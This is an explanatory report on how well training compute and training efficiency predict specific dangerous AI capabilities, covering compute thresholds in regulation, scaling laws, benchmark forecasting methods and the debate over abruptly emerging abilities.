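# How well training compute predicts specific dangerous AI capabilities when efficiency is known

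## What declared training compute and known efficiency tell an outsider

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train an AI model. Large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders may be able to track them without seeing the model. Governments have tied legal duties to compute thresholds, using compute as a proxy for what a model might be able to do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two of these thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, applied above 10^26 FLOP.

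Suppose an inspector, working for a government or under a treaty, knows a rival developer's declared training compute and its training efficiency, meaning how much performance the developer gets from each unit of compute relative to some reference method. The inspector has no access to the model but must judge whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack, such as breaking into a hospital group's network and shutting it down without a skilled human helping. This is an example of a threshold skill, a dangerous ability whose presence triggers a rule or a safeguard.

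Several steps separate declared compute and known efficiency from a judgment about a specific dangerous skill. Compute and efficiency together give effective compute, which in turn gives a pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Post-training (mostly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) then turns the pretrained network into a finished model. That model is scored on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the skill is inferred from the scores. Every step loses information, but some lose more than others.

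### Why the raw count is not enough

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. Developers normally keep such figures secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these models included some that had advanced the frontier of capability.

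The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models. The first model it estimates was trained with over 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025. An inspector who ranked models by raw compute would put Grok-3 above Claude models that set the frontier in 2026. That ranking would be wrong, and the inspector could not detect the error from the compute figures alone.

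Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's explanation on the same day. According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argued that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent growth in capability that total training compute reflects a model's ability far less well than its pretraining loss does. He even thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run passing 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 instead. McCandlish said that the higher threshold, used alone, had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

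The disclosure works against Anthropic's interests in one respect, since a lower threshold would bring more Claude models under regulation. It also flatters the company, because McCandlish presents Anthropic as more efficient than its competitors while conceding that it cannot see their figures. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that because the statement says "most", it is compatible with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure therefore shows that a model can push the frontier on less than 10^26 FLOP, but not that the strongest Claude model did.

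The count probably includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, but this is not settled. RL can use a great deal of compute. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan refers to the total FLOP of a single training run, which suggests that RL is included. In the same passage, he lists RL beside experiments and synthetic data as things that still need enormous amounts of compute, which could suggest the opposite. backslashN reports that McCandlish said on X that the count does include post-training and RL, but this is a second-hand account of a short reply. Caputo raises a similar doubt about whether the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute covers the newer sources of capability unless courts stretch its meaning.

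A careful inspector would ask for separate entries for pretraining and RL, and for the number format used in training. Chips can do more operations per second with eight-bit numbers than with sixteen-bit ones, so 10^26 eight-bit operations take less chip time than 10^26 sixteen-bit operations. Nesov's estimates for the Claude Opus models had assumed eight-bit training, but after McCandlish's statement Nesov shifted towards sixteen-bit training with less compute. The inspector would also ask whether the model was trained on the outputs of a larger one, because a count for the smaller model alone would leave out most of the compute used to produce it.

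### Effective compute and the scaling law

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by training efficiency. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP at eight times the reference efficiency has 8 × 10^25 effective FLOP, which is how many operations the reference method would have needed to do as well. Nesov's reply speculates about a real case. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that arrived later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer with those methods could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 FLOP.

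The link from effective compute to loss is a scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to many training runs of different sizes. A common form is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

In the equation L = E + A·C^(−α), L is the pretraining loss (lower is better) and C is effective compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which surname a novelist will pick next. The quantity to watch is the reducible loss, L − E, which equals A·C^(−α). The constant A sets the size of the reducible loss and depends on the text and the units of C. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

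With an illustrative α of 0.05, each tenfold rise in effective compute C multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. The developer with eight times the reference efficiency has a reducible loss 8^(−0.05), or 0.901, times that of a reference run with the same raw compute, which is about 10% lower. This developer's reducible loss is only about 1% higher than that of a reference run with ten times the raw compute. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the effective compute, roughly a millionfold increase. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. With α = 0.15, a tenfold rise would cut the reducible loss by 29%, so the inspector needs a value fitted to the reference method.

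Because the exponent is small, an error in the inspector's estimate of efficiency has little effect on the forecast loss. If the true efficiency is four or sixteen instead of eight, the reducible loss changes by only about 3.5% in either direction. But even a small error in the loss can matter, because small differences in loss can go with very large differences in what a model can do. On Anthropic's own scale, according to figures given by 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. That fall of less than a quarter spans the range from an early chatbot to one of the strongest public models in the world.

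The step from training compute to loss has the best support. Loss falls reliably as compute and data grow, and Caputo notes that developers can therefore roughly forecast the result of a pretraining run from its inputs. The forecast depends, among other things, on the developer dividing compute sensibly between a larger model and more training text. Developers sometimes deliberately train a small model for longer than the best ratio would require, because a small model is cheaper to run. The loss then ends higher than predicted, unless the efficiency figure already accounts for this choice.

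A less obvious condition is that efficiency is the same at every scale. Multiplying C by a constant is equivalent to changing A and leaving E and α alone. If a new method instead raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.055, setting the two curves equal shows that the efficiency multiplier grows in proportion to C^0.1, or by about 26% for every tenfold rise in compute. An efficiency of eight measured on small runs of 10^23 FLOP would then be nearly thirteen at 10^25. An inspector therefore needs to know the scale at which an efficiency figure was measured.

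The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss curve, proposes the measure as a common yardstick for developers. (The post calls it perplexity, which is the same quantity on a different scale.) But losses measured on different texts can't be compared directly. OpenAI's recent model GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code, and Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's scale, but this doesn't show that one model predicts text three times as well as the other. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that model families differ in their training data, their training methods and their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. There is some doubt whether even OpenAI's own curve was corrected for a change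 of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An inspector therefore needs the rival's efficiency and the reference curve to be measured on the same text.

### From the loss to a cyberattack

Pretraining loss is measured before a model's training is finished. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on the RL that follows. During RL, a model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Two developers can therefore start with equally good pretrained networks and finish with models of quite different ability (see "How much capability differs between models with the same pretraining loss"). Inferring a finished model's ability from its pretraining loss is probably the least reliable step in an inspector's prediction.

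Pretraining loss may become an even weaker limit on capability in future. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained networks into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, knowing a model's pretraining loss doesn't give an outsider a useful upper limit on what the finished model can do.

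The inspector could rely on a loss reported by the rival only if auditors were on site, because a developer can make a capable model's loss look bad. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinitely bad score on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan gives more realistic examples, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of the training adjustments) declines at the end of pretraining. This could make the loss look worse without harming the finished model, and the developer would lose almost nothing by doing it, since customers do not pay for low loss. A loss that the inspector calculates from compute and efficiency is harder to manipulate, provided the inspector does not rely on the developer's word for those two figures.

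A benchmark score depends on which tools the model has, how the tester prompts it, and how much run-time compute (compute spent while the finished model works on a task) the tester allows. These conditions can easily differ between models. In Anthropic's published comparison with OpenAI, for example, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the publicly available configuration, as 机器之心 points out. Analysts often merge many scores into a capability index, a single number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Merging averages out the quirks of single tests, but it also hides each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at chemistry can have the same index as one with the opposite strengths, and the inspector cares a great deal about which of them the rival has.

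A benchmark also differs from a real attack. A test of hacking skill usually has a fixed target and a checkable answer, while a hospital network has undocumented systems and staff who may notice an intrusion. Scores can mislead in both directions. Caputo observes that models have fallen short of their scores in many practical uses, and that they have also shown abilities nobody predicted from their training. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's curve that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

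### What it means to know the efficiency

So far "known efficiency" has meant efficiency at reducing pretraining loss. The inspector finds the efficiency multiplier by comparing the rival's loss for a given number of operations with the reference curve. This multiplier doesn't measure the effect of post-training.

An inspector might instead know the rival's efficiency on a general capability index. This multiplier compares finished models, so it is how many times as much compute the reference developer would need to reach the same index using its own full recipe, including post-training. It can differ from the multiplier for loss. For example, with invented numbers, a developer with ordinary pretraining and excellent RL might have an efficiency of two for loss and twenty for the index. The index efficiency is more useful because it lets the inspector estimate general capability directly from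 compute, without separately estimating loss and the effect of post-training. The inspector still wouldn't know how the model's skill at cyberattack compares with its general capability.

The inspector might also know the efficiency for each task separately, including cyberattack. But to know how much compute the reference developer would need to match the rival's model at cyberattack, someone must already know how good that model is at it. This version assumes the answer, so the useful question concerns the other two.

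Predicting a model's index score from its compute and index efficiency is circular if the inspector calculated the efficiency from that same score. To make a real prediction, the inspector has to estimate efficiency from the same developer's earlier models, from small test runs, or from an understanding of the methods. This always involves extrapolating, either from the last model to the new one or from small runs to a large one. A developer who changes the RL recipe between two models can make last year's efficiency estimate out of date, even if pretraining stays the same.

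### Central estimate, prediction interval and safe upper bound

Because so much remains unknown, the inspector has to give a range. The central estimate is the level that the model's true capability is equally likely to be above or below, given the known facts. A prediction interval is a range that contains the model's true capability with a stated probability, such as 90%. The safe upper bound is a level that the true capability has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. If the inspector accepts a 5% risk, this bound is the top of a 90% prediction interval, with the remaining 5% probability below the interval.

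Two narrower ranges are easy to mistake for a prediction interval. The first is measurement error. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an index of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, but that is the uncertainty left after people have tested the model. An outsider who has only compute and efficiency must expect a wider interval. The second is the uncertainty of an average. With enough past models, an analyst can estimate very precisely how capability rises with effective compute on average, but individual models still scatter around that average, and the inspector has to predict the capability of an individual model.

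The numbers in this example are invented, and "How far the safe upper bound lies above the central estimate" gives the real distances. Suppose the rival's effective compute predicts an index of 150, and finished models scatter around such predictions in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 90% prediction interval then runs from about 142 to 158, so the safe upper bound at 5% risk is 158. At 1% risk it is 162, though hardly anyone has enough comparable models to check the curve that far into the tail.

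The bound of 158 is for the index, but the question was about cyberattack. Suppose that skill at cyberattack, measured in the same points, varies around the index with another standard deviation of 5. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined standard deviation is about 7 and the bound at 5% risk rises to 162. Independence is a generous assumption if a rival has trained the model specifically to attack networks, because the model's skill would then tend to exceed what the index predicts. If the attack on the hospital network requires a level of 155, the central estimate of 150 is below that level, but the upper bound of 162 is well above it. The inspector would have to report about a one in four chance that the model can carry out the attack.

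## The case that capabilities follow smoothly from compute

The most hopeful answer to the inspector's problem is that a model's underlying ability at a task improves steadily with compute, even when its score stays near zero across many model sizes and then climbs steeply. On this view, the steep climb comes from how testers grade the answers, and an inspector who measures something finer than success or failure can detect a dangerous skill developing before the score rises.

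### How grading turns steady progress into a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". It concluded that extrapolating the scores of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the reported jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of metric.

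The argument starts with a model that writes its answer one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) at a time. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow. The chance p of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly too. Suppose also that the answer has n tokens and the tester gives credit only when all of them are right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, the score is p^n, which stays close to zero until p is high and then rises fast. If the tester instead counts the wrong tokens in the same outputs, there are about n(1 − p) of them, and that count falls steadily as the models grow.

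The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task. Suppose the attack on the hospital group's network takes 30 steps and every one has to succeed.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 30 right | Steps the model can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | about 3 |
| 0.90 | 4% | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 21% | about 14 |
| 0.98 | 55% | about 34 |

A modest rise in the success rate per step, from 0.80 to 0.98, raises the chance of completing a 30-step task from about one in 800 to better than one in two. A tester who gave 100 such tasks to a model with the 0.80 rate would have an 88% chance of seeing it fail them all.

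Pass-or-fail scores of 0% and 4% give an inspector very little to extrapolate from, but per-step error rates give much more. If the error per step has halved with each tenfold rise in compute, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the natural forecast for the next model is 2.5%, which means full success on 47% of attempts. The inspector could have forecast this rise, even though a defender would still experience it as a jump because a hospital network is either working or down.

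A small relative error in the per-step success rate, however, becomes about 30 times as large in the chance of completing 30 steps. If an inspector estimates the rate at 0.95, give or take 0.02, the chance of completing all 30 steps could be anywhere from 11% to 40%.

The success rate for each step also has to be measured under conditions like those of the real task. If the attacking model can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, a rate of 0.80 becomes 0.96, and the chance of completing every step rises from 0.1% to 29%. An attacker can't retry if its first mistake alerts the hospital's staff.

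Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula behind the last column of the table: a model completes ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. When errors are already rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake, and Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from this. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, then fed it one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter model in the Qwen3 family, fell below 50% within 15 turns. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

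Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes in this way. Accuracy measured on single steps can therefore overstate how well a model will do on a long task, by an amount that depends on the kind of model.

### Tests of the metric argument

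Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing marking, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the researchers marked the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions, and on this larger test even the smallest model scored above chance under all-or-nothing marking. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^n predicts.

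They next examined the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under two metrics. Exact string match gives credit only when the output is identical to the target. Multiple choice grade gives credit only when the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. This second metric can produce a jump even when the task doesn't require a long chain of steps. If the probability of the correct option gradually rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while that of a wrong option falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the grade changes from zero to one as soon as the correct option becomes the more likely of the two.

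The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a metric that testers use often will also turn up often among the jumps. A rescoring of LaMDA, a family of Google models, is more convincing. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to what happened. Schaeffer and colleagues also created an apparent jump by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only the pictures rebuilt to within a chosen cutoff, the skill seemed to appear suddenly.

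These experiments show that a harsh metric alone can produce a jump, but not that every jump has this cause, and the paper says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. Arithmetic is also a convenient case because it is easy to agree on what counts as a nearly correct sum. For a cyberattack, somebody has to decide what counts as partial progress and then check that the partial score predicts success at the complete attack.

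### Forecasting in two steps

A forecaster can apply this argument in two steps, first predicting task loss from the size of the training run and then predicting accuracy from task loss. Task loss is the model's loss on the correct answers to a particular test. It is more fine-grained than accuracy because it reflects how much probability the model gave to the right answer, even when it chose a wrong one.

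Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used these two formulas:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

In the first equation, L is the task loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is again the irreducible loss. The second equation is an S-shaped curve in which accuracy is at chance level when the task loss is high, climbs as the loss falls, and levels off near the top. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each test.

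To fit their scaling laws, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same data mix as two much larger models. One of the larger models had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and about 5 trillion tokens. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models combined. Its largest run used about 1/80 of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model and 1/200 of that of the 13-billion-parameter model.

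On four of eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts for both targets came within about 2 points of the real accuracy. On the other four they missed by 6.9 points on average. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model, in percent correct, were:

| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9 | 61.6 |
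| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7 | 63.8 |

For an inspector who needs an upper bound, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Six of the eight forecasts were too low, the worst two by 10 and 11 points. On ARC-Challenge, the first formula predicted a task loss 9.4% too high, and the second would have predicted an accuracy 5.5% too low even from the correct loss. These errors compounded to put the forecast 17.5% below the true score. On CommonsenseQA, an 18.5% error in the loss changed the final score by only 4.7%, probably because the accuracy curve was flatter there.

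Bhagia and colleagues found a partial warning of which tests would be predicted badly. They measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last ten saved versions. This variation correlated strongly (0.82) with the second step's later error on the 7-billion-parameter target. An inspector with a ladder could run the same check and attach wider margins to predictions for the noisier skills.

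One side experiment comes closer to the inspector's position because it makes forecasts from the total FLOP count alone, instead of from model size and amount of text. For the larger target, this raised the error in the forecast MMLU loss from 0.2% to 5.2%. Total compute does not show whether a developer trained a small model for an unusually long time. On the two ARC tests, however, forecasts from the FLOP count alone were more accurate.

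The other experiment replaced task loss with the loss on ordinary web text. Averaged over the eight tests, this reduced the relative error in the final score from 5.9% to 3.0% for the smaller target and from 6.1% to 5.4% for the larger. This helps an inspector who can calculate only a general loss. But all these models shared one recipe, so the result doesn't show that the relationship holds across developers, as Pachocki's case for loss as a master measure requires (see "How much capability differs between models with the same pretraining loss").

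Two-step forecasts can predict average scores very accurately. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a model forecast to score 0.3837 on CORE, which combines many tasks, scored 0.3865. Errors on single tasks can cancel out in such an average, but not in a forecast of the one skill an inspector cares about.

### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

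Predicting a capability directly from compute, without first predicting loss, removes one source of error. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes such a forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI fitted a power law relating the average logarithm of the pass rate to compute, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before training ended, so it could not have fitted the curve to GPT-4's result.

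OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast it published for one group was very accurate, and those for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems. Very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so OpenAI used only problems that even the small models solved at least once in many attempts. It also warned that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

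Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, made the direct method into a systematic test. Their law has two constants for each benchmark:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy as a fraction, C is training compute in FLOP, and A and α are fitted constants. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. The law produces the S-shape seen in many benchmark graphs. With an illustrative α of 0.2, a model that starts at 5% accuracy reaches 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74% after successive tenfold increases in compute.

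This law also fits the metric argument. If the chance q of getting one step right follows −log q = A/C^α, then the chance Q of getting all n steps right follows −log Q = nA/C^α. Adding steps multiplies A but doesn't change α, so a longer task has the same curve, shifted towards higher compute. If α is 0.2, a developer needs 2^5, or 32, times the compute to keep the same success rate when the number of steps doubles.

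In work presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted a scaling law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used it to forecast the performance of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than the fitted runs.

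The forecasts missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. On LBPP, a harder coding test, the error was 1.5 points, which was 13% of a low score. In a separate comparison, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger misses to errors compounding between the steps. Bhagia and colleagues tried a single combined formula with seven constants and found it worse than two steps on half their tests, so the direct law's advantage may come from having so few constants to fit.

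These errors are small, but the forecast extrapolated by only 6.7 times. The largest model in the study used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is 2,500 times larger. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) examined how the size of the extrapolation affects forecasts from a law much like OpenAI's. They used Pythia, a public family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and repeatedly forecast the performance of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. Forecasts of GSM8K scores became reliable only when the largest model used to fit the law was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute.

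They also tried forecasting from the probability that a model assigns to a worked reference solution. The constants of this version stabilized using models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of such task-level laws extrapolate reliably (see "How accurate forecasts of single benchmarks have been").

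### What the forecasts need

All the successful forecasts for a single family of models rely on a fixed recipe, in which the small models share the large model's architecture, data and training method and differ mainly in scale. Krajewski and colleagues showed that the data matters by training a second set of models in the same way on C4, a collection of web pages, without the code and mathematics in their main mix. Eight of the general tests still followed the law well, but on code and mathematics the models scored no better than chance at every compute level tested, up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

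The inspector does not have the rival's recipe and can only read the accuracy at the rival's effective compute off a curve from a reference developer's ladder. A rival who adds a lot of training data on software flaws could be far better at cyberattack than that curve implies, with hardly any change in general loss. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their laws only to models that had not yet been post-trained.

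The forecasts also need many small runs, including repeats of the same run. Marin, an open project that builds language models, made its Delphi models for this purpose. Before the largest Delphi run, which used 10^23 FLOP, Marin registered a forecast of the final loss. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the result. Benchmark scores are much noisier than loss. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) forecast the largest Delphi model's GSM8K accuracy from several smaller sets of Delphi models and missed by 3.3 points on average. The average miss was 10.2 points when the forecasts used only Marin's original run at each compute level, without repeats from different random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices).

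The hardest condition to meet for dangerous skills is that the small models must already score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because such low scores varied too much. OpenAI's 15 missing problems are another example. Every affordable small model will probably fail completely at a skill that triggers a safety threshold.

van Adrichem and colleagues have the best answer so far. They make a test easier by degrees until weak models begin to succeed, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, and then fit one curve to compute and amount of help together. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for the original test. For the Delphi models they used a stronger "teacher" model, which had seen the solution and influenced the weaker model's choice of each token.

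A forecast from runs of at most 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the 10^23 FLOP model's true GSM8K accuracy of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding runs of up to 10^22 FLOP still left it 12 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and knowledge tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how closely a model's predictions follow an expert's solution, token by token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the decisive steps when it reads them in such a solution. These measures improve smoothly during training, and using them roughly halved the error of forecasts across an 18-fold range of compute.

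Both methods rely less on small models succeeding unaided, but they require good solutions to every problem. For cyberattacks, testers would need a library of successful attacks, recorded in enough detail that they could carry out the first part of an attack and let a weak model attempt the rest. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run in this way for tasks with many steps, but they have not tried it on safety tests. Such tests are also expensive. By their estimate, a single attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000, and a forecast needs many attempts by many models.

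## The case that particular capabilities appear abruptly

Forecasts from small models work only when those models already show some trace of the skill. People who think capabilities appear abruptly see this as the main problem. They accept that loss falls smoothly as effective compute grows, but they argue that a particular skill can be missing from one model and present in a larger one, and that nobody knows beforehand at what scale it will appear. In recent experiments, random choices in a training run also partly determined whether a model acquired a skill at all. If that holds for dangerous skills, an inspector could know a rival's compute, efficiency and entire training recipe and still not know whether its model can break into a hospital group's network.

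### The early evidence

GPT-3's arithmetic is the standard example of a capability that appears abruptly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. According to Wei and colleagues' compute figures, this tenfold rise in accuracy took about 13 times as much training compute.

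Ganguli and colleagues compare abrupt changes in specific capabilities to daily weather, which varies more than seasonal averages do. A single task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely changes. They warn that harmful skills might appear in the same way, without any sign in smaller models.

All-or-nothing marking could explain much of the jump in addition scores. It is a less obvious explanation for the jump on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, because each answer is a single yes or no rather than a string of digits. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10^23, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that their architecture or training objective was at fault, and suggested a different design.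 But Google's PaLM, which shared GPT-3's basic design, scored above chance once its training compute reached 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Wei and colleagues use this case to show how misleading a flat curve can be. An inspector who trusted the developers' explanation in 2020 would have expected more compute to make no difference.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also addresses the objection that abrupt jumps result from how answers are marked. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat. However, the loss did not show at what scale the scores would start to rise. Forecasters can use a smooth measure to predict success only if they know what value of it corresponds to success.

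Part of the apparent abruptness came from comparing too few models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and similar studies often had about five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, and a steep S-curve with so few points looks like a sudden jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) added many more public models and found smooth S-curves on four of the BIG-Bench tasks. It could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to forecast where the steep part would begin, which is a good answer to the claim of abruptness on those tasks.

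### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, produced better evidence for abrupt change by comparing models at the same pretraining loss. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested versions saved throughout training. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to rise.

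The scores climbed gradually after the threshold, but this is nearly as much of a problem for a forecaster as a sudden jump. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, and all 28 stayed close to chance on the four tests. A forecaster with only those models would have had no sign that the scores would ever rise, despite having plenty of data.

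To answer the scoring objection, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, stayed flat until the same loss threshold. The second was the Brier score, which had made the jumps in LaMDA's scores disappear. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress at the task.

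A model that puts all its probability on option A every time has an average Brier score of 1.5 if each letter is correct a quarter of the time. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is half the error, but neither model has learned anything about which answer belongs to which question. Only a score below 0.75 shows such knowledge, and the tested models did not reach one until their loss fell below 2.2.

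The same reasoning casts some doubt on forecasts that use task loss to predict capabilities. A model can assign more probability to the correct answer only because it has become better at predicting text of that kind. If its probability for the wrong answers rises just as fast, the model is no better at choosing the correct one.

There are other explanations for the bend. Du and colleagues used continuous measures only on the two multiple-choice examinations, so all-or-nothing marking could still explain the results on GSM8K. For MMLU, the answer format probably matters. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave models with 7 billion parameters two versions of the test. The models scored 25.9%, about chance, when they had to name the letter of the right option, and 37.5% when they had to judge which answer text was the most likely continuation.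 The 37.5% score had risen steadily during training. A model with 13 billion parameters suddenly improved on the letter version after about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous measure.

The models evidently knew some of the answers well before they could pick a letter. Du and colleagues note that RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, showed no bend, which counts against the format as the explanation. They think the bend appears because MMLU is harder. Even if the format is responsible, the inspector still has a problem, because a model might know a great deal about software flaws before it can operate the tools that exploit them. Learning to operate the tools could turn that knowledge into a usable skill fairly quickly.

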